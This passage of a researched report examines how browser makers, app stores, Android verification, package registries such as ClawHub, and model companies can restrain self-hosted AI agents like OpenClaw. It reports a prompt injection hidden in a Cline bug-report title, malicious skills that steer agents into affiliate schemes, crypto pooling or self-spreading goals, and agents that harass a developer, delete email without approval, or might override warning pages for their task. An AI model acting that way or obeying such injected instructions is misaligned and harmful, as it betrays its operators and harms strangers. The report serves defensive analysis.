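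Adding a warning-list check to OpenClaw would be fairly easy. Google's *Overview* of the current protocol lists the service as free for non-commercial use, so OpenClaw's developers could have their software check each address before the agent opens it. This would cover the agent's browser and its built-in page fetcher, but not downloads that the agent starts from a command shell. The software would also have to stop the agent when it found a match, because an unattended agent might read a warning page written for people, decide that its task matters more and look for the link to continue.

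Even a complete check would mostly protect operators from attackers. It would do little for people an agent harms, because an agent that harasses someone on GitHub or cancels a stranger's gym booking is visiting legitimate sites. An operator who wanted to visit a listed site could also turn the check off.

### Extensions and remote disabling

Browser makers have more power over extensions, the small programs that people add to a browser. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft run extension stores, review submissions and can remove a listing. They can also disable copies that people have already installed, which they can't do with a program like OpenClaw. In February 2021, Google disabled The Great Suspender, a popular Chrome extension for saving memory, and told users it was malware, after a new owner had added suspicious code.

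OpenClaw can use the operator's everyday Chrome through an extension, which lets the agent work in accounts that are already logged in while the operator is away and sends orders by phone. The alternative connection, through Chrome's debugging interface, requires someone at the computer to approve a prompt the first time. If Google disabled the extension, it would interrupt unattended access to those accounts on many machines at once.

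Disabling the extension would not stop the agents. They could still use their separate browser, which needs no extension, and the operator could log in to the same accounts there. Chrome also lets developers load an extension from a folder on their own computer, so removing it from the store would not prevent people from sharing the code. Disabling the extension would be most useful if attackers had taken it over, because most operators would then want Google to disable it and would have no reason to work around the block.

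## App stores and operating-system checks

Browser makers can disable an extension because they control both the extension store and the browser. Apple and Google have similar power over phone apps, but the makers of desktop operating systems have much less control over what people install. Self-hosted agents mostly run on desktops and rented servers, so the strictest controls apply to devices they rarely run on.

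### From developer account to remote shutdown

A developer who wants to publish a phone app for giving orders to an agent first needs an account with Apple or Google, which normally means paying a fee and proving their identity. The store can then ban the developer, and the fee and identity check make it harder for them to return under another name.

The store then reviews the app with automated scans and, particularly at Apple, human testers. Reviewers see only how the app behaves during review, and a developer can switch on a harmful function later from a server. Apple added a rule against this practice in October 2026. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) calls the practice "bait-and-switch".

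Code signing lets a device detect whether an app was altered on its way to the user. The developer's tools compute a hash of the program and sign it with a private key that only the developer holds. A certificate links the matching public key to the developer. The device recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. A valid signature shows who released the program and that nobody has altered it since, but criminals can sign malware in the same way.

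If an app turns out to be harmful, the store can remove its listing. This prevents new downloads, but installed copies keep working and no longer receive security updates from the store.

Google and Apple can also disable apps that are already installed. In March 2011 Google removed about 50 apps infected with the DroidDream malware from its store and deleted them from people's phones. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had misused to distribute a data-collecting app to the public outside the App Store. Every app signed with that certificate stopped opening, including harmless ones that Facebook's employees used at work.

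### Phones and desktops compared

| System | Installing from outside the maker's store | Main check on outside software | What the maker can do after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Possible for most people only in some markets | Apple's own review and signature | Revoke the certificate, so the app won't open |
| Android | Allowed | A malware scan and, increasingly, a check that the developer is registered | Disable or delete the app |
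| Mac | Allowed | Notarization, which the owner can override | Revoke the certificate or delete the program |
| Windows | Allowed | A reputation warning, which the owner can usually override | Quarantine the program with the built-in antivirus |

In some places, iPhone users can now get apps from outside Apple's App Store. Apple used to name the European Union and Japan as such places in its guidelines, but since June 2026 it has referred to "some markets and certain platforms", according to the change tracker ConductAtlas (2026). Anyone can also build an app and install it on their own iPhone with a free developer account, but the app stops working after seven days.

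Apple expects developers who distribute Mac programs outside the App Store to submit them for notarization. Its computers scan each program for known malware, usually within minutes and without human review, and issue a ticket. The Mac checks for this ticket when someone first opens the downloaded program. If the ticket is missing, the Mac blocks the program until the owner approves it in the system settings.

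Malware has passed this scan. In August 2020 researchers found that Apple had notarized Shlayer, then one of the most common kinds of Mac malware. Apple revoked the certificate, but within days the attackers were distributing new copies that Apple had also notarized.

Windows is less strict and runs unsigned programs. For most developers, the practical benefit of signing is fewer SmartScreen warnings. Thieves can also steal signing keys and use them to sign programs under an innocent company's name.

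### How much malware gets past review

The stores' own totals mostly count what they stopped. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in 2025. That number doesn't show how many harmful apps got through or how many of the terminations were mistakes. Google reported keeping 1.75 million apps that broke its rules off Google Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million the year before. The total may have fallen because fewer people tried to publish bad apps or because Google caught a smaller share of them. Both companies' totals also include apps that broke privacy or spam rules but weren't malware.

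In an independent study, *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021) used a security company's records of apps installed on 12 million Android devices in 2019. Google Play accounted for 67% of unwanted installations, a category that includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware, because it accounted for 87% of all installations. Other app stores accounted for 5.7% of all installations but more than 10% of the unwanted ones, so an installation from one of them was a little over twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play.

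The security company Zscaler found 239 malicious apps on Google Play between June 2024 and May 2025, with a combined 42 million downloads. Google Play serves roughly 100 billion downloads a year, so this is about one download in 2,400. The true share is probably higher, since Zscaler could count only the apps it recognized as malicious, though a download doesn't always lead to harm. In early 2025, researchers at Kaspersky found apps on both Google Play and Apple's App Store that searched people's photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

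Reviewers also have more submissions to check. AI-assisted development contributed to an 84% jump in App Store submissions in one quarter, according to Gadget Hacks. In June 2026, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said developers were submitting well over 1,000 apps an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*. That is at least 168,000 a week. If a person spent ten minutes on each, Apple would need at least 700 reviewers working 40 hours a week.

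Even with plenty of time, app store reviewers would struggle to predict what an agent will do. They can check its code for malware, but nobody has identified any in the matplotlib case, and a reviewer would not have seen the agent's personality file or the rejected code proposal.

### Apple's limits on apps that run new code

Apple's Guideline 2.5.2 fits agents better. It requires apps to be self-contained and, according to Gadget Hacks, bars them from downloading, installing or running code that adds functions or changes their behavior after review. The rule is older than AI coding tools, but an agent that writes and runs a script does almost exactly what it prohibits.

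The iPhone enforces part of this by blocking ordinary program code that lacks a valid signature. It can't do the same for scripts that an approved app interprets, such as those in a web page, so Apple relies on its reviewers for those. Google Play similarly bans executable code downloaded from elsewhere, except for some interpreted code.

In early 2026 Apple applied the rule to "vibe coding" apps, which build software from a user's plain-language description. It blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode unless they made changes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026). The dispute was mainly about previews, which let users try the new software inside the app. Under a compromise described in The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates*, Replit would open its previews in an outside browser and Vibecode would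 stop making apps specifically for Apple devices.

A third company also tried moving previews to a web browser, with less success. Apple had been blocking updates to its app, Anything, since December 2025. Co-founder Dhruv Amin submitted a version with the change, but Apple rejected it and removed the app on 26 March. The Mac developer Michael Tsai, who collected reports on the dispute in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, asked why Apple had approved such apps if they broke a long-standing rule. Vercel's v0, a comparable app, reportedly faced no such limits. An Apple spokesperson said the policy was not aimed at vibe coding.

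Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a "total lie" and said he was willing to go to court, according to iClarified's *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (2026). In May Apple approved Replit's first update in four months, which included a new agent. Apple warns developers in its *App Review Guidelines* that "new apps presenting new questions may result in new rules at any time", so companies building agent apps can't easily know in advance what Apple will accept.

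A companion app for a self-hosted agent can avoid most of this trouble, because the agent runs its code on another machine and the phone only sends and receives messages. OpenClaw's phone apps can also display pages the agent has made and give it access to the camera and location. Apple requires software embedded in an app, such as small web-based programs, to follow the store's rules, and developers need permission before giving that software access to the phone's own functions, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*. A strict reviewer could use that rule against a companion app, but the developers could probably comply by removing a few features.

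### Google's developer verification

Android lets people install apps from outside Google Play, which is known as sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that it would require the developers of these apps to verify their identity and register each app.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Google opens verification to all developers |
| June 2026 | Google begins adding a service to most Android devices that checks whether an app is registered |
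| August 2026 | Google launches accounts for hobbyists and a way for users to bypass the check |
| 30 September 2026 | The requirement takes effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from seven stores |
| January 2027 | Planned start of the worldwide rollout, with the same seven stores |
| Following months | Planned extension to every source of apps |

In early December 2026, the requirement covers only Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo, in four countries. It will apply last to apps from independent stores and websites, although they are Google's main reason for the policy. According to daily.dev, Google says malware is 90 times more common in sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Kotzias and colleagues found only a twofold difference, but they compared Google Play with other stores and included advertising software. They also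 found that direct downloads from websites, though rare, were riskier than downloads from those stores.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that millions of registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installations. This figure is based on installations, so thousands of rarely installed apps could be unregistered without changing it much.

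Google says its Android developer verification confirms who the developer is but does not review the app's content, according to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer*. A criminal could still register with a stolen or borrowed identity, but would need another identity after each ban. Nobody has yet measured how much verification reduces malware.

#### Ways around the check

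People can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls the advanced flow. Simons (2026) lists the steps in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The user turns on a setting in the developer options, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

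The delay is meant to stop telephone scams. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains that scammers stay on the line and talk victims through turning off the phone's protections. Restarting the phone ends the call and any remote connection, and the delay gives the victim time to think or ask someone.

A user can avoid the wait by connecting the phone to a computer and installing the app with Android Debug Bridge (adb), a developer tool. The requirement applies only to devices that Google has certified, so it does not cover independent versions of Android such as GrapheneOS. Hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing government identification.

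#### F-Droid's objections

F-Droid is a non-profit store for free and open-source Android apps. In September 2025, its board member Marc Prud'hommeaux warned that requiring developers to register their apps' identifiers and signing keys with Google would create a "choke point" (Ticong, 2025, *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree*). F-Droid said that it couldn't take over those identifiers on developers' behalf or force volunteers to register, and that the rule would end the project in its current form. According to Android Authority, it also pointed out that Google Play itself has repeatedly hosted malware.

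Google replied in Android Developers' *Let's talk security* that sideloading "is not going away" and that verified developers could distribute their apps wherever they liked. Android Authority noted that this did not address F-Droid's concern, which was about developers who would not or could not register.

Google has made concessions since then, including the advanced flow and a registration guide for open-source stores. In June 2026 Forsythe announced tools that let a store register apps on behalf of developers who give permission. The tools should reduce the paperwork, but users still need the bypass to install apps from a developer who refuses to deal with Google.

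Keep Android Open, a campaign against the policy, argues that malware authors can register while dissidents often can't. It also objects that the bypass runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change at any time without updating Android. The campaign exaggerates when it says Google will block every unregistered app with no way to opt out, but its worry about the bypass is reasonable, because Google could later extend the 24-hour wait to a week.

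F-Droid is still operating. In September it announced version 2.0, its biggest update in a decade, according to *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026). The requirement won't reach F-Droid's users until 2027, so its full effect on F-Droid is not yet known.

Developer verification would add little accountability for self-hosted agents because it identifies an app's developer rather than the person running the agent. OpenClaw's developers are already public, and Google estimates that registering takes less than ten minutes. Shambaugh needed to know who was operating the agent MJ Rathbun, and he couldn't have learned that from a register of app developers.

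### When governments asked for an AI app's removal

Authorities in South Korea and Germany tried to restrict the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data. DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download and run, so these cases show fairly clearly what pressure through an app store can achieve.

In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads from both stores on 15 February 2025, on the recommendation of the Personal Information Protection Commission. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed available. The commission could only advise users not to enter personal information. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

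The suspension lasted about ten weeks and worked because DeepSeek wanted to keep its South Korean customers and could change its own practices. An anonymous operator with no customers would have much less reason to negotiate.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its app. When it did neither, she notified Apple and Google on 27 June that the app was illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The companies had to assess the complaint promptly but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app. Neither is known to have removed it in response.

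Neither action affected DeepSeek's downloadable models. Copies were already on other companies' servers and private computers around the world, and a self-hosted agent could use one without contacting DeepSeek. Running a local copy would even have solved the problem the regulators had raised, that users' data was going to China.

Officials have also asked stores to act against particular uses of AI. San Francisco asked Apple to remove eight apps that could make intimate images of people without their consent, according to AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2026). Apple later tightened its rules, in October 2026, to require developers to prevent and remove such images. This rule is easier for a store to enforce than a ban on harassment by agents, because reviewers can test whether an app produces the images.

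### What removing a companion app would do to an agent

If Apple and Google removed OpenClaw's phone apps, new users couldn't get them from the two main stores, but existing copies would keep working. If the companies also disabled those copies, agents would lose access to the phones' cameras and locations. An agent on a laptop or rented server would otherwise keep running.

The operator could still give the agent orders through WhatsApp or open its control page in the phone's browser. To block the messaging route, the stores would have to remove apps that billions of people use, and the operator could still send messages from a computer.

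The checks on desktop computers don't offer much more control. OpenClaw's main program is written in JavaScript and runs inside Node.js. macOS can check the signature on Node.js but treats OpenClaw's code much like a document that Node.js has opened. If Apple blocked Node.js to stop OpenClaw, it would also break a lot of unrelated software. The recommended installation command also normally avoids the notarization check, for the same reason it avoids SmartScreen. Most servers run Linux, which has no single maker that could impose a check.

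Apple and Microsoft could go further and treat OpenClaw as malware. In July 2019 Apple silently deleted a hidden web server that Zoom had installed on customers' Macs. The server stayed on the Mac after people removed Zoom, and a flaw let websites pull users into a video call with the camera on. Like OpenClaw's gateway, the server ran in the background and came from outside the App Store.

However, Zoom cooperated with the removal, and few customers knew they had the server or wanted it. OpenClaw's operators installed it on purpose, so if Apple deleted it, many would reinstall it, turn off the protection or switch to a modified copy that the protection didn't detect. Those who gave up would probably be the less technical and less determined operators, including many whose agents had never harmed anyone.

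The same tool would work much better against a malicious imitation of OpenClaw, or against software that attackers had installed through an agent, because operators would want that software removed, as they would a hijacked browser extension.

Android's new check will more directly affect operators who run OpenClaw on a spare Android phone using Termux, a Linux-style command-line app that most people install from F-Droid or GitHub. Once the requirement covers those sources, new users will have to install Termux through the advanced flow or adb unless its developers register. This would delay a new operator by a day at most.

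## Package and skill registries as a filter on what agents install

Operators get OpenClaw and many of its skills through public registries, which can reject a harmful component for everyone at once. Neither macOS nor Windows closely checks OpenClaw's own code. The JavaScript registry npm and the Python registry PyPI have dealt with malicious uploads for years. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, began receiving them within weeks of becoming popular.

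### Where a registry can intervene

A package registry differs from an app store mainly in that programs do most of the downloading. A developer names a package, and an installer fetches it and every package it depends on, often hundreds. Few people look at these dependencies, some of which run code as soon as they are downloaded. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) identified 219 malicious PyPI packages, 94.4% of which attacked during installation.

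A registry's control starts with the publisher's account, where it can require a second login step or ban the publisher. But anyone can open an account on PyPI, and a new package normally goes live at once. Much of the scanning therefore happens after publication, and outside researchers do a lot of it. If they report something suspicious, PyPI can quarantine the package, which hides it from installers while staff decide whether to delete or restore it.

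Registries and security databases publish advisories to warn people who have already installed a bad package. Each advisory names the affected versions. npm's audit command checks a project's packages against these advisories and warns the developer, who still has to remove the bad package.

In an emergency, a registry can stop accepting new packages. PyPI did so temporarily in March 2024 after a mass upload of malware under names resembling those of popular packages, according to *CHASE* (2026).

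### How long malicious packages stay up

Hijacked versions of well-known packages usually disappear within hours. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token to release malicious versions of an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for two and a half days at most where the removal time is known. Even in three hours, many people can install a malicious release of a popular package. People and programs download semver, a small npm library for comparing version numbers, about a billion times a week, or six million times an hour.

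These were well-documented attacks, mostly on packages that many people watch. Obscure malware can stay available much longer. *CHASE* mentions a PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was available from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads.

Automated scanning of new packages works fairly well. *MalGuard* (2025) covered all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. The system flagged 144, reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, and PyPI removed 109. Most of the 31 false alarms were test demos, and the rest were pranks. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a scan of 91,949 packages over 37 days found about 2.5 malicious packages and two false alarms a day, few enough for staff to check by hand. A registry can examine the whole package, so it is much better placed to spot harmful code than an internet provider is to spot harmful agents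 in household traffic. Neither study could show how many malicious packages its scanner missed.

Users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. Santos-Grueiro calculated that refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious ones, and that waiting a week would have kept out 40. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, now waits one day by default, although it will install a newer release if no older one fits. The delay holds back urgent security fixes, and it helps only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime.

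### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for credentials, including npm publishing tokens, which let a program publish without a person logging in. It then used the tokens to release infected versions of that developer's packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 packages, but a second wave followed in November.

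GitHub then revoked npm's "classic" tokens, which did not expire, and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days. It also encouraged trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from the project's registered build system, so there is no long-lived token to steal. This moves the risk to the build system. Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware includes 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the project's own trusted publisher.

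Installers can use the same records to look for signs of theft. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional setting that rejects a release if it carries weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one did. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those were blocked because of one legitimate security fix to semver, which a maintainer had published by hand. The registry's records can show that a release was published in an unusual way, but not whether the maintainer approved it.

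An attack of this kind has already happened. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that someone hid an instruction in the title of a bug report to Cline, an AI coding tool whose developers used an AI model to sort such reports. By also exploiting several other flaws, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The copy of OpenClaw was genuine, so a malware scan of it would have found nothing wrong.

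### ClawHub's first malicious skills

In January 2026, publishing on ClawHub took only a text file and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that nobody verified publishers' identities, so attackers looked like any other newcomers. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) that OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they couldn't review submissions fast enough.

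Koi Security then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign. Those 335 posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and misspellings of ClawHub's own name. Each required the user to first install a "prerequisite" program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Two of the other six contained working code with a hidden backdoor. By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824 out of more than 10,700 skills. Koi sells tools for controlling what employees install and promoted them in the same post, but other researchers found the same campaign.

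A few accounts published most of the malicious skills in two counts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a count of 1,184 malicious skills from 12 publishers, one of whom uploaded 677. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills, of which 81% came from two accounts and 86% used a fake prerequisite. Totals vary partly because attackers republish the same skill under new names, and some studies, including *Technical Report* (2026), count every copy. Banning a handful of publishers could therefore remove most of the malicious skills, but a banned publisher needed only another week-old account to return.

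ClawHub first added a button for reporting skills, according to The Hacker News. Within about a week of Koi's report, it also began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines.

### How the VirusTotal check worked

According to OpenClaw's announcement of the partnership, ClawHub packs a skill's files into a ZIP archive with fixed compression settings and timestamps, so that the same contents always produce the same archive. It then computes the archive's SHA-256 hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analyzed that archive, ClawHub gets the result immediately.

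The lookup matches only exact copies. The archive also includes the publisher's details, so the same skill from a new account should have a different hash. When there is no match, ClawHub uploads the whole bundle. VirusTotal's Code Insight tool, which uses Google's Gemini model, reads the instructions and any scripts or other files they refer to. It then summarizes what the skill would do, such as downloading and running outside code or reading sensitive data.

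ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones but left them available, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily, in case one that had seemed clean turned out to be malicious.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) shows why the second stage was necessary. No antivirus engine flagged a skill called "Yahoo Finance", which contained almost no code. Code Insight did, because the skill's instructions required users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. That program was a trojan on Windows and a password stealer on Macs.

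OpenClaw warned that the scan was "not a silver bullet", and attackers soon got past it. OpenSourceMalware found that two accounts had published 40 skills that sent users to the fake OpenClaw tool site hosted at Vercel. The skills contained no malicious code and scanned clean. Vercel had taken the site offline by 9 February, which disabled the download there for all 40 skills at once.

### Later scanners and the current rules

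OpenClaw later built its own reviewer, ClawScan, an AI agent based on OpenAI's Codex. In June 2026 OpenClaw added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated and actual behavior. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan weighs the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a search for dangerous code patterns, along with the publisher's record, and gives a verdict before the skill appears in the catalog. A SkillSpector finding can't block a skill by itself.

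ClawHub's *Security Audits* lists the main results as Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. A separate risk level shows how much power the skill would have. For example, a skill that can publish posts from the operator's account may get a Review label and a medium risk level even if it isn't deceptive. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose and whether the publisher has disclosed them.

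According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw refuses to install community releases that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. If the label is Review, OpenClaw prints the findings and continues the installation. It skips this check for skills from official publishers, which is risky given how often attackers have taken over trusted accounts on npm.

ClawHub also has rules for publishers, which OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* sets out. Signed-in users can report a skill, and moderators can hide it or ban its publisher. A daily automated check looks for abusive publishers. It can warn them and, if the problem continues past the deadline, may suspend or ban their accounts without human review. Publishers can appeal. OpenClaw prohibits repeatedly uploading removed content without fixing it, but allows large catalogs if the skills are genuinely different and people use them.

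### What got past the checks

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed password stealers on Macs, using the same kind of fake prerequisite as the January campaign. One had passed ClawHub's audit, and the other had no verdict. A third skill carried the original campaign's malware in a form that scanners tended not to examine fully. The security company JFrog had publicly identified the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

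The other two skills exploited the agent's role. One posed as a financial adviser and directed the agent to recommend products through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations by updating a list on an outside website, so rescanning the skill itself would not reveal the change. The other got agents to pool their operators' cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate the price of a new token.

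ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 didn't say how many of the registry's tens of thousands of skills it had examined, so its count of five can't be used to estimate how many such skills got through. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, now lists one of Koi's security products among its own, so two of ClawHub's most prominent critics have a commercial interest in the problem.

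Other evidence suggests that most malicious skills do eventually disappear from ClawHub. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 from ClawHub. By 15 July, only 23 could still be found in the registry's records, all labelled malicious or suspicious. The study does not show how quickly the others disappeared, or whether ClawHub or their publishers removed them.

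ClawHub would need a lot of staff to replace automated checks with human ones. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the registry almost doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. Publishers created 26,229 of these in March alone. At ten minutes each, reviewing that month's skills would have taken about 4,400 hours, or 27 full-time employees, not counting updates. User feedback doesn't replace staff review, since 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment.

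### How far the scanners agree

The OpenClaw Foundation has released a dataset of scan results for 67,453 skills, taken from ClawHub on 31 May 2026. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports that the three scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468, and 82% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. The authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were assessing their own organizations' tools.

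| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 that ClawScan called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and files or sites with a bad reputation | 7.7% | 150 |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | Risky instructions, excessive permissions and undisclosed behavior | 48.7% | 14 |

Koc and colleagues plausibly attribute the disagreement to the scanners' different purposes, since a virus scanner isn't designed to flag a skill for requesting too many permissions. But the figure of 14 for SkillSpector is misleading because the scanner returned no result for the other 192 malicious skills. It flagged every malicious skill for which it did return a result, so the data don't show that it is bad at recognizing malware.

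The dataset can't show how common malicious skills are either. ClawScan's verdicts come almost entirely from an OpenAI model, and the release includes no human labels to check them against. The dataset covers the public skills on a single day, which presumably leaves out those ClawHub had already deleted. ClawScan called 0.3% of the skills malicious, far below Koi's 12% in February, but the registry had grown more than twentyfold by then and the two used different methods. ClawScan labeled another 38% suspicious, which means only that users should look more closely. One of these was a TV remote-control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer, who hadn't properly disclosed other ways of sending it commands.

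Xiong and Zhang compared scanners with human judgment. Two reviewers with security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results and decided whether each was concerning enough to need human review. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills they would have flagged, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

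The reviewers were looking for any serious concern, not just malware, so these results are less alarming than they sound. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, chosen because their files exactly matched an archive from March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry. Still, the results are good evidence that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

### Why skills are harder to judge than code

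Most malicious skills so far have delivered ordinary malware, which scanners can recognize once they have the program. A skill can also do harm through its instructions alone, a problem VirusTotal summed up as "The malware is the workflow." A package has to contain or download code to steal a file, but a skill can tell the agent to send the file somewhere using tools the operator has already provided.

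The same instruction may be legitimate in one skill and harmful in another. For example, a skill that summarizes email has to read private messages and send the result somewhere. SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the computer were slightly more common among skills that ClawScan rated clean (1,196) than among those it rated suspicious (996). A reviewer has to know what the user expects the skill to do, which may not be clear from the wording alone.

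A skill's effect also depends on the setup of the agent that installs it. An instruction to delete old files could be harmless on an isolated test machine but disastrous on a laptop holding years of work. A registry can test a skill in a sandbox and record what the agent does, but an agent with a different model, permissions and memories may act differently. Koc and colleagues consider such tests the most accurate method but too expensive to apply easily to a whole registry.

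Some skills alter the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* describes two that recast the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" and used a script to rewrite its prompt so that its purpose included spreading itself and gaining influence. This has no equivalent among ordinary packages, which have no written goals for another package to edit.

A registry can also refuse a skill that mainly threatens other people. ClawScan marked one browser skill as malicious because it openly promoted ways to get past websites' bot protections, although it might have served its operator well. This is one of the few checks in the installation process that could protect strangers from an operator's agent, but it works only when the skill's purpose is apparent.

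### Ways around ClawHub

OpenClaw's public GitHub archive of ClawHub kept malicious skills after the registry had removed them, so for several months people could still get them from OpenClaw itself. OpenSourceMalware, which had raised the issue with the OpenClaw team several times, reported in February that many people were copying the archive. The archive was no longer accessible when Xiong and Zhang tried to update their copy in June, but closing it did not remove copies that people had already made. PyPI has the same problem with mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other organizations run. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors.

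OpenClaw can also install a skill from a Git repository or a folder on the operator's computer, and operators can import one as a ZIP file. When installing from a repository or folder, OpenClaw checks that the instruction file is readable but doesn't use ClawHub's malware verdicts. Someone could also email a skill to a friend without it passing through ClawHub.

Another catalog, skills.sh, is partly connected to ClawHub. OpenClaw can install skills.sh entries through ClawHub, which finds the exact version on GitHub but labels it "Not scanned by ClawHub". An operator used to seeing warnings may ignore this label. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covered registries beyond ClawHub and confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, so the problem isn't limited to one registry.

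An agent can also write its own skills. OpenClaw's Skill Workshop lets the agent create and update them without asking, and each change takes effect immediately. OpenClaw saves the previous version, so the operator can undo a bad change, but no registry reviews the new version.

Like browser warnings, ClawHub's checks mainly protect operators from attackers. An operator looking for a calendar tool has no reason to avoid the checks, but one who wants a tool for harassment can get it elsewhere or have the agent write it.

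### What happens to skills already installed

When ClawHub removes a skill, installed copies stay on operators' disks. OpenClaw's documentation gives a command that operators can run to uninstall a skill, but mentions no way for ClawHub to delete it remotely. Operators can also run a command that checks an installed skill against ClawHub's current verdict. Clawdex, a similar tool from Koi, can check installed skills against Koi's own list of malicious ones.

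Neither tool helps operators who never run it. ClawHub could send warnings through OpenClaw's update check, which most installations presumably leave on, and let operators opt in to automatic removal of confirmed malware. Browser makers already disable harmful extensions this way. Operators might reasonably object to giving ClawHub that power, especially if it also removed skills they wanted to keep.

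Uninstalling a skill may also come too late. According to Unit 42, some early malicious skills scheduled a task on the computer that kept contacting the attacker after the skill was gone. Changes a skill made to the agent's prompt may remain too. The operator would need to check the agent's files, remove any other malware and replace every password the agent could reach.

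## Model companies, hosting firms and websites as alternative control points

A package registry has little influence over an agent once the operator has installed everything the agent needs. The model company, the hosting firm and the websites the agent visits still interact with it whenever it works. They can also respond to what a single agent does, whereas a registry can only judge a component that many agents share.

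### What a model company can see and refuse

Each call to a commercial model includes the agent's instructions and memories. The company whose model wrote MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh therefore probably received the agent's personality file, its research on Shambaugh and the text of the post before the agent published it. No other intermediary could see the attack as clearly that early.

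A model company can train its models to decline certain requests, filter out particular answers, or suspend the customer's account. A refusal affects only one task, while a suspension stops all of the agent's work until the operator connects another model.

A model company that sees the prompt may still not recognize the harm. People have good reasons to ask for a critical article about a named person, and the company can't easily check whether the accusations are true. It also knows only what the agent's software sends. When Summer Yue's agent deleted her email, the software had already dropped her instruction to wait for approval, so the model company would have seen what looked like an ordinary clean-up.

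Screening also affects people who never chose to use the model. An agent that manages someone's inbox sends the model company emails from that person's friends, patients or clients, and a company looking for harmful agents has to scan those too.

### Subscription rules for outside agents

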